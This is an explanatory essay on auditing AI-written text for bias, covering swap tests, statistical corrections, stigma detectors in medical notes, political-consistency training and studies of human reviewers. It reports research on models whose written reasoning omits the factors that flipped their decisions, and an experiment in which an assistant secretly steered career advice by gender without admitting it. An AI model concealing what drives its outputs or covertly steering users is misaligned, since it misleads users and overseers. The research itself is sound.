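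Suppose a model writes "led" half the time and "supported" half the time, whatever the person's name. If it writes one review for Adam and one for Ana, there is a one-in-four chance that Adam gets "led" and Ana gets "supported". A full-length review contains many such choices. With ten independent choices, the chance that at least one goes against Ana is about 94%. A reviewer who looks for any difference will therefore nearly always find one, even when the model treats both names the same.

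The reviewer can check how much the drafts vary when nothing important has changed. One way is to generate Ana's summary several times. Another is to reword the notes without changing their meaning, for example by writing "new employees" for "new staff". If some of Ana's drafts include "led" and mention the supplier, the contrast with Adam's is very weak evidence of bias.

Researchers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a repeat of an earlier experiment that had found statistically significant differences between demographic groups. For four of the five differences, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also had a significant effect. The apparent racial bias may largely have been the model's general sensitivity to wording. The original experiment therefore could not establish that the model was biased, though it may still be.

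A few more pairs make the evidence much stronger. Under the same half-and-half model, the chance that five pairs in a row would all favour Adam on the verb is about 1 in 1,000. That figure holds only if the reviewer decided in advance to look at the verb, and the result applies only to these notes and these two names.

Published tests are much larger. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), researchers put 200 names into 211 short biographies. They had 19 models judge pairs that differed only in the name, 30 pairs at a time, for up to 100 rounds. They then ran 2,964 statistical tests. At the usual threshold, about 148 of those would come out positive by chance even if no model were biased, so they corrected for the number of tests. Nobody could do this for one annual review, so a reviewer who suspects a pattern needs an audit of many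 outputs.

### What else a name changes

Besides chance, another problem is that names can suggest more than gender. "Ana" may suggest a Spanish or Portuguese background and "Adam" does not, so a consistent difference between the drafts using each name could be due to ethnicity.

Names also suggest social class. Highly educated black mothers more often choose Jalen and Nia, while less educated black mothers more often choose DaShawn and Tanisha. In a survey experiment by Gaddis (2017), people were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as black names. Someone who swaps Emily for Tanisha to test for racial bias may therefore also change the person's apparent class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) examined this problem with data from five studies in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, notes that earlier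 researchers had tested whether the names they used signalled race, but not what age people associated with them.

Two names chosen to match in race and gender can still give different impressions of a person. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) reports ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social characteristics, and the ratings varied widely even within a single race and gender.

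Those studies are about how people perceive names, but models also react to more than a name's gender. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. Gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the name's popularity and race. The effects also depended heavily on the sentence, which is a good reason not to treat a result from one sentence as a fact about the model. The ranking may not apply to annual reviews, because the task was to pick a name rather than describe a person.

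Researchers have found partial ways around the problem. In *EQUITRIAGE*, one test changed a patient's gender but kept the name, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another changed only the name, from Keisha to Aaliyah, and kept the gender and race. If the second change alters the output as much as the first, gender is probably not the cause. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring, added "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" after each of 25 gender-neutral names.

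Both methods have drawbacks. A man called Keisha is unusual, which may affect a model's output. Listing pronouns after a name may also lead a model to describe the person as younger or more progressive, though this is only a guess. For a single review, the simplest version is to replace "Ana" with "the employee" throughout the notes and change only the pronouns.

### Facts that belong to one identity

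Some records can't be fairly gender-swapped, such as the mastectomy histories that Rickman excluded. *EQUITRIAGE* likewise excluded pregnancy-related cases and testicular, ovarian, prostate and cervical complaints.

Facts that look easy to swap can also cause problems. If Ana's notes mentioned that she returned from maternity leave in March, Adam's version would change this to paternity leave. Paternity leave is far shorter in many countries, so the two sets of notes would no longer describe the same absence, and a model might be right to treat them differently. The reviewer can leave such a sentence out of both versions for the swap test and judge by hand whether the draft handles it fairly.

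### Where published standards are stricter or looser

Wikipedia, the APA and the press all have rules that overlap with this procedure, but each developed its rules for a different kind of writing. A draft could satisfy one set and still be unfair by another.

Wikipedia's rules are the closest match. *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) recounts that the neutrality policy dates from February 2001 and was the first policy English Wikipedia adopted. In June 2026, a working group proposed a much shorter version for smaller Wikipedias, which would require articles to reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources. Neutrality here means representing the sources faithfully and giving each view its proper weight. The draft about Ana doesn't meet this standard, because it roughly just puts something nice beside each criticism.

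Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, quotes the policy's instruction to "Avoid stating seriously contested assertions as facts" in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*. He argues that a consensus editors have to enforce may not be a consensus at all, and that the position they enforce may not be neutral. A commenter on the June proposal went further and denied that any neutral point of view exists. These objections are strongest against the final step, proportion, and weak against tracing, because people of any outlook can see that Ana's notes contain "led" and not "supported".

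The APA's guidelines are for academic writing and are mostly about groups. Augusta University's *APA 7th Citation Guide* quotes the association's definition of bias as an "implied or irrelevant evaluation" of the groups a writer describes. That definition gives reviewers good reason to mark what a sentence takes for granted and to check whether identity details are relevant. But most of the faults in Ana's draft concern one employee and would not obviously break a rule about groups. The *APA 7 Bias Free Language Guidelines* also warn that they are not rigid rules, because language changes.

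Press rules are deliberately looser than a reviewer of case notes or references would want, because the Editors' Code protects newspapers' right to be partisan. The *Daily Mail* once reported that Tony Blair had tried to "wriggle out" of giving evidence to a committee of MPs, a phrase that would be hard to defend in a personnel file. IPSO rejected Blair's complaint because the paper had several sources, had presented the account as a claim and had printed his denial.

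The Editors' Code of Practice Committee explains that the Code's rule on irrelevant details does not cover a person's sex, and that no part of the discrimination clause covers age. A newspaper could therefore mention that a chief executive is a 61-year-old woman without having to justify either detail. For a reference or a case note, the Associated Press rule about using the same standards for men and women is the better guide.

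### Which steps have evidence behind them

The swap-test experiments described here were audits of hundreds or thousands of texts. They show that the test can reveal a pattern in a model's output and that noise is easily mistaken for bias, but they don't show that swapping the name in one set of notes helps a reviewer make a better decision about the draft.

The omissions in Rickman's care summaries and the blurred responsibility in Park and colleagues' stories are a strong reason to check whether the passage accurately conveys what is in the record, as well as whether the record supports what the passage says. Neither experiment addressed how many more faults a reviewer would catch this way.

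The advice on attribution, identity details, even-handed comparison and proportion comes from editors and regulators, who developed it by arguing over real articles and complaints. IPSO's rulings, for example, show how a regulator applies a rule to a hard case, which is useful to anyone facing a similar one, but they do not test whether newspapers that follow the rule describe people more fairly.

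The same is true of newer advice written for AI. In November 2026, KU News' *Avoiding AI biases in communications work* reported on a checklist by Mugur Geana, a journalism professor at the University of Kansas, for people who use AI to draft news stories and publicity. Its four parts are testimonial credibility, interpretive completeness, representation and institutional accountability. Geana draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, which includes the harm of giving someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. A reviewer can usefully ask whether this has happened in Ana's notes, which contain other people's opinions of her emails and nothing from Ana herself.

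## What can automated checks find?

In a paired audit, a program runs the same swap on hundreds of records and counts the differences, because a single swapped pair can't distinguish bias from chance. This gives the strongest automated evidence that a model treats groups unequally. Other programs, called detectors, check one passage at a time and flag wording that may be unfair. Detectors are quick and often score well in published tests, but in ordinary use most of their flags may be wrong.

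### How a paired audit works

Suppose the bus company wants to know whether its software reports parents' complaints more readily when the driver is a woman than when the driver is a man. It has files on 200 drivers, each with one minor complaint.

The auditor makes two versions of every file, one about a woman and one about a man, with all other facts the same. The way the versions state the person's identity can affect the result. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, put racial labels into stock sentences, such as a definition of a cartoonist, and had language models rate each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Most of the models wrongly rated sentences as negative more often when the label was "White" than for the average group. The researchers suspect this happens because the label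 itself is unusual, since writers usually don't mention that someone is white. If so, an audit that writes "white" in one version and "Black" in the other is partly measuring how unusual the label is. For gender, using pronouns largely avoids this problem.

The software then summarises each version several times under the same instructions. Before reading the summaries, the auditor decides what to count, in this case whether a summary mentions the complaint. An auditor who chose the measure afterwards could pick whichever difference happened to appear.

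The statistical test is easiest to see with one summary per version, where it is called McNemar's test. Suppose that in 130 of the 200 pairs, both summaries mention the complaint or neither does, so these pairs show no preference. In 48 of the other 70 pairs, only the woman's summary mentions it, and in 22 only the man's does. If the software treated men and women alike, each of those 70 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

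With ten summaries per version, the auditor can work out how often the complaint appears in each version and subtract, which gives one number per file. The 2,000 pairs are not independent evidence, because all the summaries of one file share its quirks. To test the average difference, a program can swap the "woman" and "man" labels at random, file by file, thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

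The size of the gap matters as well. In this example the complaint appears 13 percentage points more often for women, which could affect someone's career. But an audit with many thousands of pairs can find a statistically significant difference that is too small for any reader to notice.

### Counterfactual fairness as a formula

The audit is a practical version of counterfactual fairness, the standard Rickman applied to care summaries. The formal definition is:

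> P(Yₐ = y | x, a) = P(Y_b = y | x, a), for every possible output y and every alternative identity b

Here *a* is the person's actual gender (or other identity), *b* is a different one, and *x* is everything else in the record. Yₐ is what the model writes about the person as she is, and Y_b is what it would have written if her gender had been *b*. The formula means that the model should be exactly as likely to write any given summary of a woman as it would have been if she had been a man. It compares probabilities because a model can summarize the same record differently each time.

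Fully defining "if she had been a man" requires a theory of how gender affects the rest of the record, because a male Joan Hewitt might have had no complaint in his file. A swap test avoids that question by changing only the pronouns and leaving the complaint in.

### Why many comparisons need correction

Auditors often compare many words at once. If an auditor tests 1,000 words at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will show a "significant" difference by chance, even if the model is perfectly fair. Some will lean towards men and some towards women, so anyone looking for a stereotype will probably find a few words that fit it.

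The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each word then needs a p-value below 0.00005. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real differences.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method tolerates some false alarms and limits their share of the results. The auditor ranks the words from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each one a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 5%. The auditor then finds the last word in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and accepts that word and every word ranked above it. Here are invented results for six words:

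| Rank | Word | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complex | 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 2 | unable | 0.020 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 3 | frail | 0.024 | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 4 | pleasant | 0.030 | 0.0333 | Yes |
| 5 | stubborn | 0.045 | 0.0417 | No |
| 6 | daughter | 0.600 | 0.0500 | No |

"Pleasant" is the last word within its limit, so the auditor accepts four words, including "unable", which exceeded its own limit. Without correction, "stubborn" would have counted too, while the Bonferroni correction would have left only "complex". If an auditor accepts 100 words by this method, roughly five or fewer should be false alarms on average. This guarantee assumes the tests are independent or tend to move together, which may not hold for words that replace each other, such as "led" and "supported".

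### Biases that a model does not mention

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers can check it for bias, but it may omit some of what influenced the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated paired audit that looks for these omitted influences. The paper applies the audit to seven models making yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, loans and university places.

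A language model first reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might sway a decision, such as religion or formal writing. For each feature, a model then writes two versions of many applications, one that makes the feature prominent and one that removes it. The model under test decides on both versions. If its decision flips between them, another model checks whether the reasoning cited the feature as a justification. Even dismissing the feature as "not a factor" counts as citing it. Arcuschin and colleagues report a feature as an unmentioned bias if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of these flipped cases and the flips significantly favour one version (McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction). The program stops testing a feature early if it is unlikely to qualify or the evidence for it is already strong, which cuts the cost by about a third.

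In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, across 2,500 applications. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair, the applicant's debts were the same share of income in both versions. The model justified rejecting one version by framing the debts as an insurmountable problem, and approving the other by framing them as outweighed by good credit.

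In the hiring test, every model had at least one bias that it did not mention. Where a model had a gender bias, it favoured women by about 3 to 5 points, and the racial biases favoured Black candidates by similar amounts. One model, QwQ-32B, also preferred candidates who spoke Spanish. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or not, and speaking Spanish may be a good reason to hire someone.

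A model's own explanation of why it wrote something is weak evidence that gender or religion played no part. But the method was built for yes-or-no decisions, so to audit how texts describe people, someone first has to turn each text into a number.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Counts chosen words | Context, and any wording not on the list |
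| Sentiment score | Rates how positive or negative a text sounds | Harm in pleasant words, such as a summary that plays down illness |
| Trained classifier | Learns from examples that people have labelled | Whatever the labellers overlooked, and unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Model judge | Follows written instructions to rate or compare texts | Varies with the judge and the instructions |

Anyone can check the count from a word list, but word lists did far worse than Wan and Chang's trained classifier at recognising agentic and communal sentences. Sentiment scores are a poor measure of fairness. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025) point out in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* that sentiment concerns emotional tone, whereas stigma concerns social harm. A fair report of a serious illness, for example, sounds negative. Sentiment programs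 may also disagree with one another, and the two that Rickman used had a correlation of only 0.09. Model judges are the most flexible because they can compare a summary with its whole record, but the judges of the ReTold-2k stories often disagreed about who had escaped blame.

A weak measure is less of a problem in a paired audit, because its mistakes tend to affect both versions equally. Rickman found the gaps in Gemma's summaries of women just by counting words. This doesn't hold when the measure's own scores change with gender or race, as the sentiment ratings did in Kohankhaki and colleagues' experiment. An auditor can check for this by running the measure on the paired source records, where the scores should not differ.

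### Matched questions about opposing subjects

Phan and colleagues, mostly from the US-based Center for AI Safety, used looser pairs in their May 2026 study of political slant. They matched 50 subjects associated with the American left with 50 associated with the right, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights. Eighteen of the pairs are people, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan.

For each subject, researchers asked a model to say how good, bad, right or wrong it was. They used five phrasings, from "Argue that" to "Tell me how", the latter with and without "Don't hold back!" This produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model. In one published example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity under ten headings, but declined to make a "blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered narrower criticisms of governments and extremists. A reader who saw only one of these answers might find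 it reasonable.

Model judges rated the answers for two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge read both answers in a pair, using the list of 38 slanting techniques as a guide, and rated the asymmetry between them as none, a little or a lot. For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge rated each answer separately on how fully it did what the user had asked. Each score is the average of its ratings, expressed as a percentage.

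The second name is misleading because the score averages helpfulness across both sides and does not compare them. A model that fully answered every question about the left and refused every question about the right would score 50%, the same as a model that half-answered every question.

The two scores guard against different ways of looking fair. A model that hedges every answer will seem even-handed and be of little use. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the highest Sentiment Consistency of any model without the researchers' special training, at 48.6%, but its helpfulness was 24.4%. A model that argues whatever the user wants has the opposite problem. These are the main results, with GPT-5.5 as the judge:

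| Model | Average of the two scores | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 36.3% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 78.3% | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57.0% | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
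| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

OpenAI's average fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2% for GPT-5.5, so newer models were not steadily better. The phrasing of the question also had a large effect on scores. Grok 4.1 Fast's Sentiment Consistency was 71.0% when the prompt began "Argue that" and 18.0% when it began "Tell me how".

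### Training a model to be consistent

The large gains for Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Phan and colleagues wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues.

Half of the prompts asked how good or bad something was, and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewarded direct, substantial answers. The other half said "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written two reference answers meant to sound neutral, one with a left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant. The judge placed Qwen's answer on a five-point scale between them.

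An answer in the middle of the scale earned 4 points, an answer one step to either side earned 2, and an answer at either end earned 1. The program multiplied this score by 3 if the answer was helpful, by 1 if it was evasive, and by 0 if it was broken. Qwen therefore earned 12 points for a balanced, helpful answer, 4 for a balanced but evasive one, and 3 for a helpful but heavily slanted one.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. Qwen rose from 82% to 98% on an Anthropic benchmark that measures whether a model helps both political sides equally. Another test used a long series of forced choices to estimate how a model values people's lives. Before training, Qwen's choices implied that white people's lives were worth about 38 times as much as those of other racial groups, on a geometric average of the published figures. After training, the typical gap was about threefold.

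Instructions alone did much less. Anthropic publishes a passage on even-handedness that it gives Claude Opus 4.7 in its own chat product. Adding it raised the model's Sentiment Consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but cut its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, so their average hardly changed.

### Model judges and the limits of symmetry

Language models assigned all these consistency scores. Phan and colleagues sensibly used one model as the judge for training and another for the final test, though both used the same list of techniques. They repeated the final test with three more judges. The trained Qwen had the best average each time, but its Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2% with DeepSeek as the judge to 61.5% with GPT-5.5.

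Only first place stayed the same under every judge, although the researchers conclude that the ranking of models held. Among the six untrained leading models, GPT-5.5 came first when it was the judge and fourth when Gemini was. The evidence that training helped is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one company's model is fairer than another's. Comparing the judges' rankings would not reveal a blind spot that all four share.

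A harder problem is whether symmetry is the right goal. If one of two politicians from opposing parties has been convicted of taking bribes, accurate answers to "Tell me how bad he is" would differ between them in length, harshness and certainty. An automated judge that required similar answers would reward a false picture of at least one of them. Phan and colleagues list false balance as a form of bias, and they acknowledge that the midpoint between left and right isn't necessarily the consensus view. But their reward has no separate term for accuracy, so the training could still push a model towards false balance.

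A narrower symmetry is easier to defend. A writer can require the same evidence for claims about both politicians, and use "said" for both, and still reach different conclusions about them. The judge's list includes both standards, but a single score combines them with differences that the facts may justify.

The helpfulness score is also a poor guide for anyone who writes references or case notes. The judge's instructions count heavy hedging as a failure and emotional appeals as a strength, because the user asked for a one-sided case. A fair profile of Obama would therefore score badly as an answer to "Tell me how bad Barack Obama is". A swap test works better for descriptions of private individuals, because both versions contain the same facts, so any consistent difference needs an explanation.

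### Detectors of stigmatising language in medical notes

Hospitals have good reason to want a detector, because one clinician's label, such as "drug abuser", can stay in a patient's record for years as staff copy old notes into new ones. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that staff typed only 18% of inpatient progress notes by hand and copied or imported most of the rest.

Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, built a detector for stigmatising language about addiction. They searched intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital for terms that official guidance discourages, such as "alcohol abuse". Then they used rules and an addiction specialist's judgement to remove harmless uses, such as a patient describing himself as drunk. This left 38,552 stigmatising notes. They combined these with about as many other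 notes to train and test a small version of Llama 3.

The F1 score combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of target notes it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Averaged over stigmatising and other notes, the trained model scored 0.970. The same model without training, but with the guidance in its prompt, scored 0.890, and a keyword search scored 0.680. The gaps were wider on notes that all contained a suspect term, where only the context could show whether the term was stigmatising (a "junky" cough has nothing to do with drugs). On those notes, the scores were 0.896, 0.690 and 0.340 respectively.

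The labels began with a word search, so notes that stigmatised someone in words outside the search were labelled clean. The specialist reviewed 93 notes that were labelled clean but flagged by the trained model, and judged 10 of them to be stigmatising. When the researchers prompted the model to explain its 93 flags, it reversed 45 of them. Its explanations are evidently not a reliable way to decide which flags to trust.

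Detectors' results also depend heavily on their setup. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) tested two small Llama models on 3,643 hospital notes, about half of them stigmatising. They varied the model, the randomness of its output and whether the prompt included six labelled examples. Across the 12 combinations, the share of stigmatising notes caught ranged from 2% to 94.1%.

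The examples made the most difference. Accuracy ranged from 51.9%, barely better than calling every note clean, to 70.2%. Even the most accurate setup wrongly flagged more than half of the clean notes. Many mistakes came from long, dense notes in which a model misclassified a neutral account of a severe illness as a judgement on the patient. Averaged over all setups, accuracy ranged from 55.8% on plans of care to 69.4% on emergency department notes.

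Better instructions can help models detect stigmatising language. Chen and colleagues tested five models on sentences containing words that often stigmatise patients, such as "noncompliant". The models averaged 69.4% accuracy when asked a plain yes-or-no question, and 80.7% when the prompt pointed to the suspect word and described five signs of stigma, including doubt about the patient's honesty. With 32 labelled examples added, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.901, close to the 0.931 achieved by an older kind of model trained on 3,543 sentences.

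### Detectors that work better for some patients

The older, trained models in that comparison were more accurate overall than the prompted models but less consistent across demographic groups, so a hospital that chose a detector on overall accuracy alone would have picked the less consistent kind. The share of stigmatising sentences the trained models caught for an age group differed from the middle of the range by as much as 10.8 percentage points. For prompted models, no such gap by sex, age or race exceeded 1.5 points.

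Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, found much larger gaps for gender-expansive patients, a group that includes transgender and non-binary people. They labelled 754 notes and found stigmatising language in 62.3% of those about gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of the others. Part of the difference came from clinicians using the wrong pronouns or other gendered words, but without those cases the figure for gender-expansive patients was still 41.8%.

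The detectors were themselves unfair. BERT wrongly flagged 14 of 27 clean notes about gender-expansive patients but only 5 of 59 clean notes about other patients, a gap of 43 percentage points. The best detector's gap was 16 points. Xue and colleagues cut this gap to about 7 points, without losing accuracy, by setting a different threshold for each group. This method requires data on which patients are gender-expansive. The result also rests on very few notes, since a single false alarm among those 27 changes the rate by almost 4 points.

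A detector that reads only the note may be unable to find some stigma. *From Context to Care* (Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter, 2025) gives the example of a patient who mentions using tobacco in cultural ceremonies, and a doctor who records a warning about smoking. No word in such a note is insulting, but it arguably treats the patient's religious or cultural practice as a bad habit. Haldar and colleagues add that communities, and people within them, disagree about which terms are respectful. A detector with one fixed standard will therefore misjudge some terms for some people.

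### Why most flags can be wrong

Test collections often contain about as many biased passages as fair ones. Real collections usually don't, and this changes what a flag means.

Suppose 5% of a company's passages are biased, and a detector flags 90% of biased passages (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of fair ones alone (its specificity). Out of 1,000 passages, it flags 45 of the 50 biased ones and 95 of the 950 fair ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or about 32%, are correct. If half of the passages were biased, as in many tests, 90% of the flags would be correct.

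Sethi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their detector on notes from hospitals in Wisconsin. It scored 0.978 on a balanced sample of 4,144 notes, but 0.759 on the full set of 288,130, where only 0.72% were labelled stigmatising. Both tests included the same 2,072 stigmatising notes, so the lower score comes from false alarms among the other notes. The published scores imply that only about a third of the detector's flags on the full set were correct, although it classified the great majority of notes correctly.

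A detector can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. In the 5% example, a reviewer who reads the 140 flagged passages finds 45 of the 50 biased ones and can skip the other 860. But a company that automatically rewrote every flagged passage would mostly be changing fair ones.

If a second detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, running it on the flagged passages would raise the share of correct flags to about 81%, but it would also miss about five more of the biased passages. Two language models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes, and then the second adds little.

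## How well do human reviewers notice biased text?

When a detector flags wording, a person usually has to decide whether it is unfair, and organisations without a detector rely on people alone. Experiments suggest that people often miss an AI system's bias and carry some of it into their own work. Most participants, though, were students or online volunteers, and nobody had told them to look for bias. There is much less evidence about people who check generated text as part of their job.

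### Career plans written with a biased assistant

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested whether a writing assistant's gender bias ends up in what people write with it. They asked 123 students at an English-medium university to write a career plan of at least 200 words for an invented undergraduate. Each student received one of four short biographies, in either a male or a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns.

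About a third of the students wrote without AI. The others had to consult an AI assistant at least three times before submitting their own final text. For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to suggest careers based only on the person's experience and skills. For the other, it had hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones, without admitting it.

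The researchers scored the plans with the classifier that Wan and Chang had built to label sentences as agentic or communal. A plan's score is the share of its sentences that are agentic, so a plan with 12 agentic sentences out of 20 scores 0.6. The gap is the average score of the plans for men minus the average for women. For comparison, the researchers also had the model write 800 plans by itself under each set of instructions.

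| Who wrote the plans | Score for men | Score for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Students with the neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Students with the biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |
| Neutral model alone | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Biased model alone | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |

The biased assistant had no significant effect on the plans for men, but it made the plans for women significantly less agentic than in either of the other groups. The average for the women's plans was a little under halfway between the averages for students writing alone (0.632) and the biased model writing alone (0.288). The students evidently didn't just copy the assistant, but much of its bias remained in their essays.

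The biased assistant also affected which jobs participants recommended. Hossain and colleagues called a job stereotyped if one gender makes up more than 60% of its US workforce. Of the plans written with the biased assistant, 71% recommended a job that matched the stereotype for the person's gender, compared with 45% of those written without AI and 39% of those written with the neutral assistant.

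None of the 42 students who had used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions. On average, they thought it had influenced their career recommendations slightly less than students with the neutral assistant thought theirs had. They had little chance of noticing the bias because each wrote about only one person and had nothing to compare the suggestions with.

The gap was 0.032 with the neutral assistant and 0.242 with the biased one. Both ran on the same model, Llama 3.3, so the difference came from the hidden instructions and not from the use of AI itself. Students who wrote alone also showed bias, with a gap of 0.117, so an organisation that banned AI assistants would still have the biases of its staff.

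It is less clear that the neutral assistant made the students fairer. Each average comes from only 19 to 23 essays, and the plausible range for the neutral group's gap, from -0.054 to 0.122, includes the 0.117 gap among students without AI. The gap narrowed mostly because the plans for men were less agentic, while the plans for women hardly changed. The biased instructions were also blunter than a company would be likely to write, so a commercial assistant might have a smaller effect that is even harder to notice.

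### Choosing applicants for interview

Employers often count on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's bias, and some laws require human oversight. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online in the US.

In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés. Two applicants were White and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, which helped hide the purpose of the study. All five were men. Participants had four minutes to read everything and then had to choose three applicants to interview, so anyone who rejected the unqualified man had to take two from one racial group and one from the other. The first round had no AI recommendations. In the other three, participants saw AI recommendations that the researchers had simulated.

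Participants favoured White and non-White applicants about equally when they had no AI recommendations or even-handed ones. To simulate moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which real models had favoured White applicants. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, the simulated AI favoured White applicants about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed the bias, the figures were 26% and 25%.

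Under severe bias, the AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Participants still followed its recommendations in roughly 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the job and the direction of the bias. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington that unless the bias was obvious, people were "perfectly willing to accept" it.

People who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them were still influenced by some of the biased ones. Their choices barely changed when severe bias matched the usual stereotype, with White men recommended for high-status jobs and the others for low-status ones, but shifted by an average of 49 percentage points when the bias went the other way. They may have recognised only the more familiar kind of discrimination, although this analysis was exploratory.

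The experiment shows how readily people follow biased recommendations, but not whether they would notice biased wording, such as a summary that says a woman "supported" a project she led. In one respect, the participants had an easier task than someone reviewing a summary, because they could compare the applicants' résumés side by side.

### Suggestions that people accept or reject

In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write short stories on a phone, most of them with a keyboard that suggested up to three next words. The suggestions followed a stereotype in some stories, for example by making a president a man, and went against it in others. The researchers recorded people's decisions word by word.

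Without suggestions, people wrote about 15 male presidents for every female one. When the keyboard suggested only women, the ratio fell to 2.4 to 1. For doctors, it fell from 6.3 to 1.2. Still, the unexpected gender did not become the more common one in any scenario, partly because people often overrode suggestions of that gender. In a story about a detective's partner, they were significantly less likely to accept a word that made the partner a woman than one that made the partner a man.

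Stereotyped suggestions, by contrast, made no significant difference to the characters' gender, which seems to conflict with the essay experiment, where a biased assistant clearly made the writing more stereotyped. But the stories were already so lopsided that the suggestions could hardly make them more so. The keyboard also suggested only single words, while the students in the essay experiment could ask for whole passages. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

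A story has no source record to check against, so people who rejected a female president weren't making an error. But if reviewers have the same habits, they will question unexpected descriptions more often than stereotyped ones, and their edits could add bias to a fair draft.

An assistant can also change what its users believe. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had people write about contested issues while an AI system offered biased completions. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The participants' own opinions moved towards the views in the completions. Most of them called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", as The Transmitter reports. The study measured opinions about policies, not individuals, so it doesn't show whether a slanted case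 note changes a social worker's view of a client. But it does suggest that a reviewer who has absorbed a draft's point of view may not notice.

### Professionals who check real drafts

A direct test would put biased wording into generated texts and count how much of it professional reviewers caught. Nobody seems to have published such a test with clinicians or social workers. In *Human or machine*, 93.3% of 60 people who edited translations agreed that they check a text more carefully if they think AI wrote it, but this is self-reported and doesn't measure what they catch.

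The closest thing to a direct test is a study at the University of California, Davis, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In it, 31 physicians assessed draft notes that an AI system had written from recordings of their own appointments. One question was whether a note included or omitted anything that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable or legally protected group. The physicians answered yes for 4 of 356 notes (1.1%) and rated two of those four as potentially serious.

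The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study may have found few biased notes because such notes were rare or because they missed most of them. The study can't distinguish the two, since the researchers didn't plant any bias and no independent reviewer checked the notes. Each physician also judged notes one at a time, so they could easily have missed unequal treatment of men and women.

The same physicians reported other faults much more often, finding omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%. They could compare the draft with their own memory of the appointment, usually within a few hours, which a manager reading a summary of someone else's case notes cannot do.

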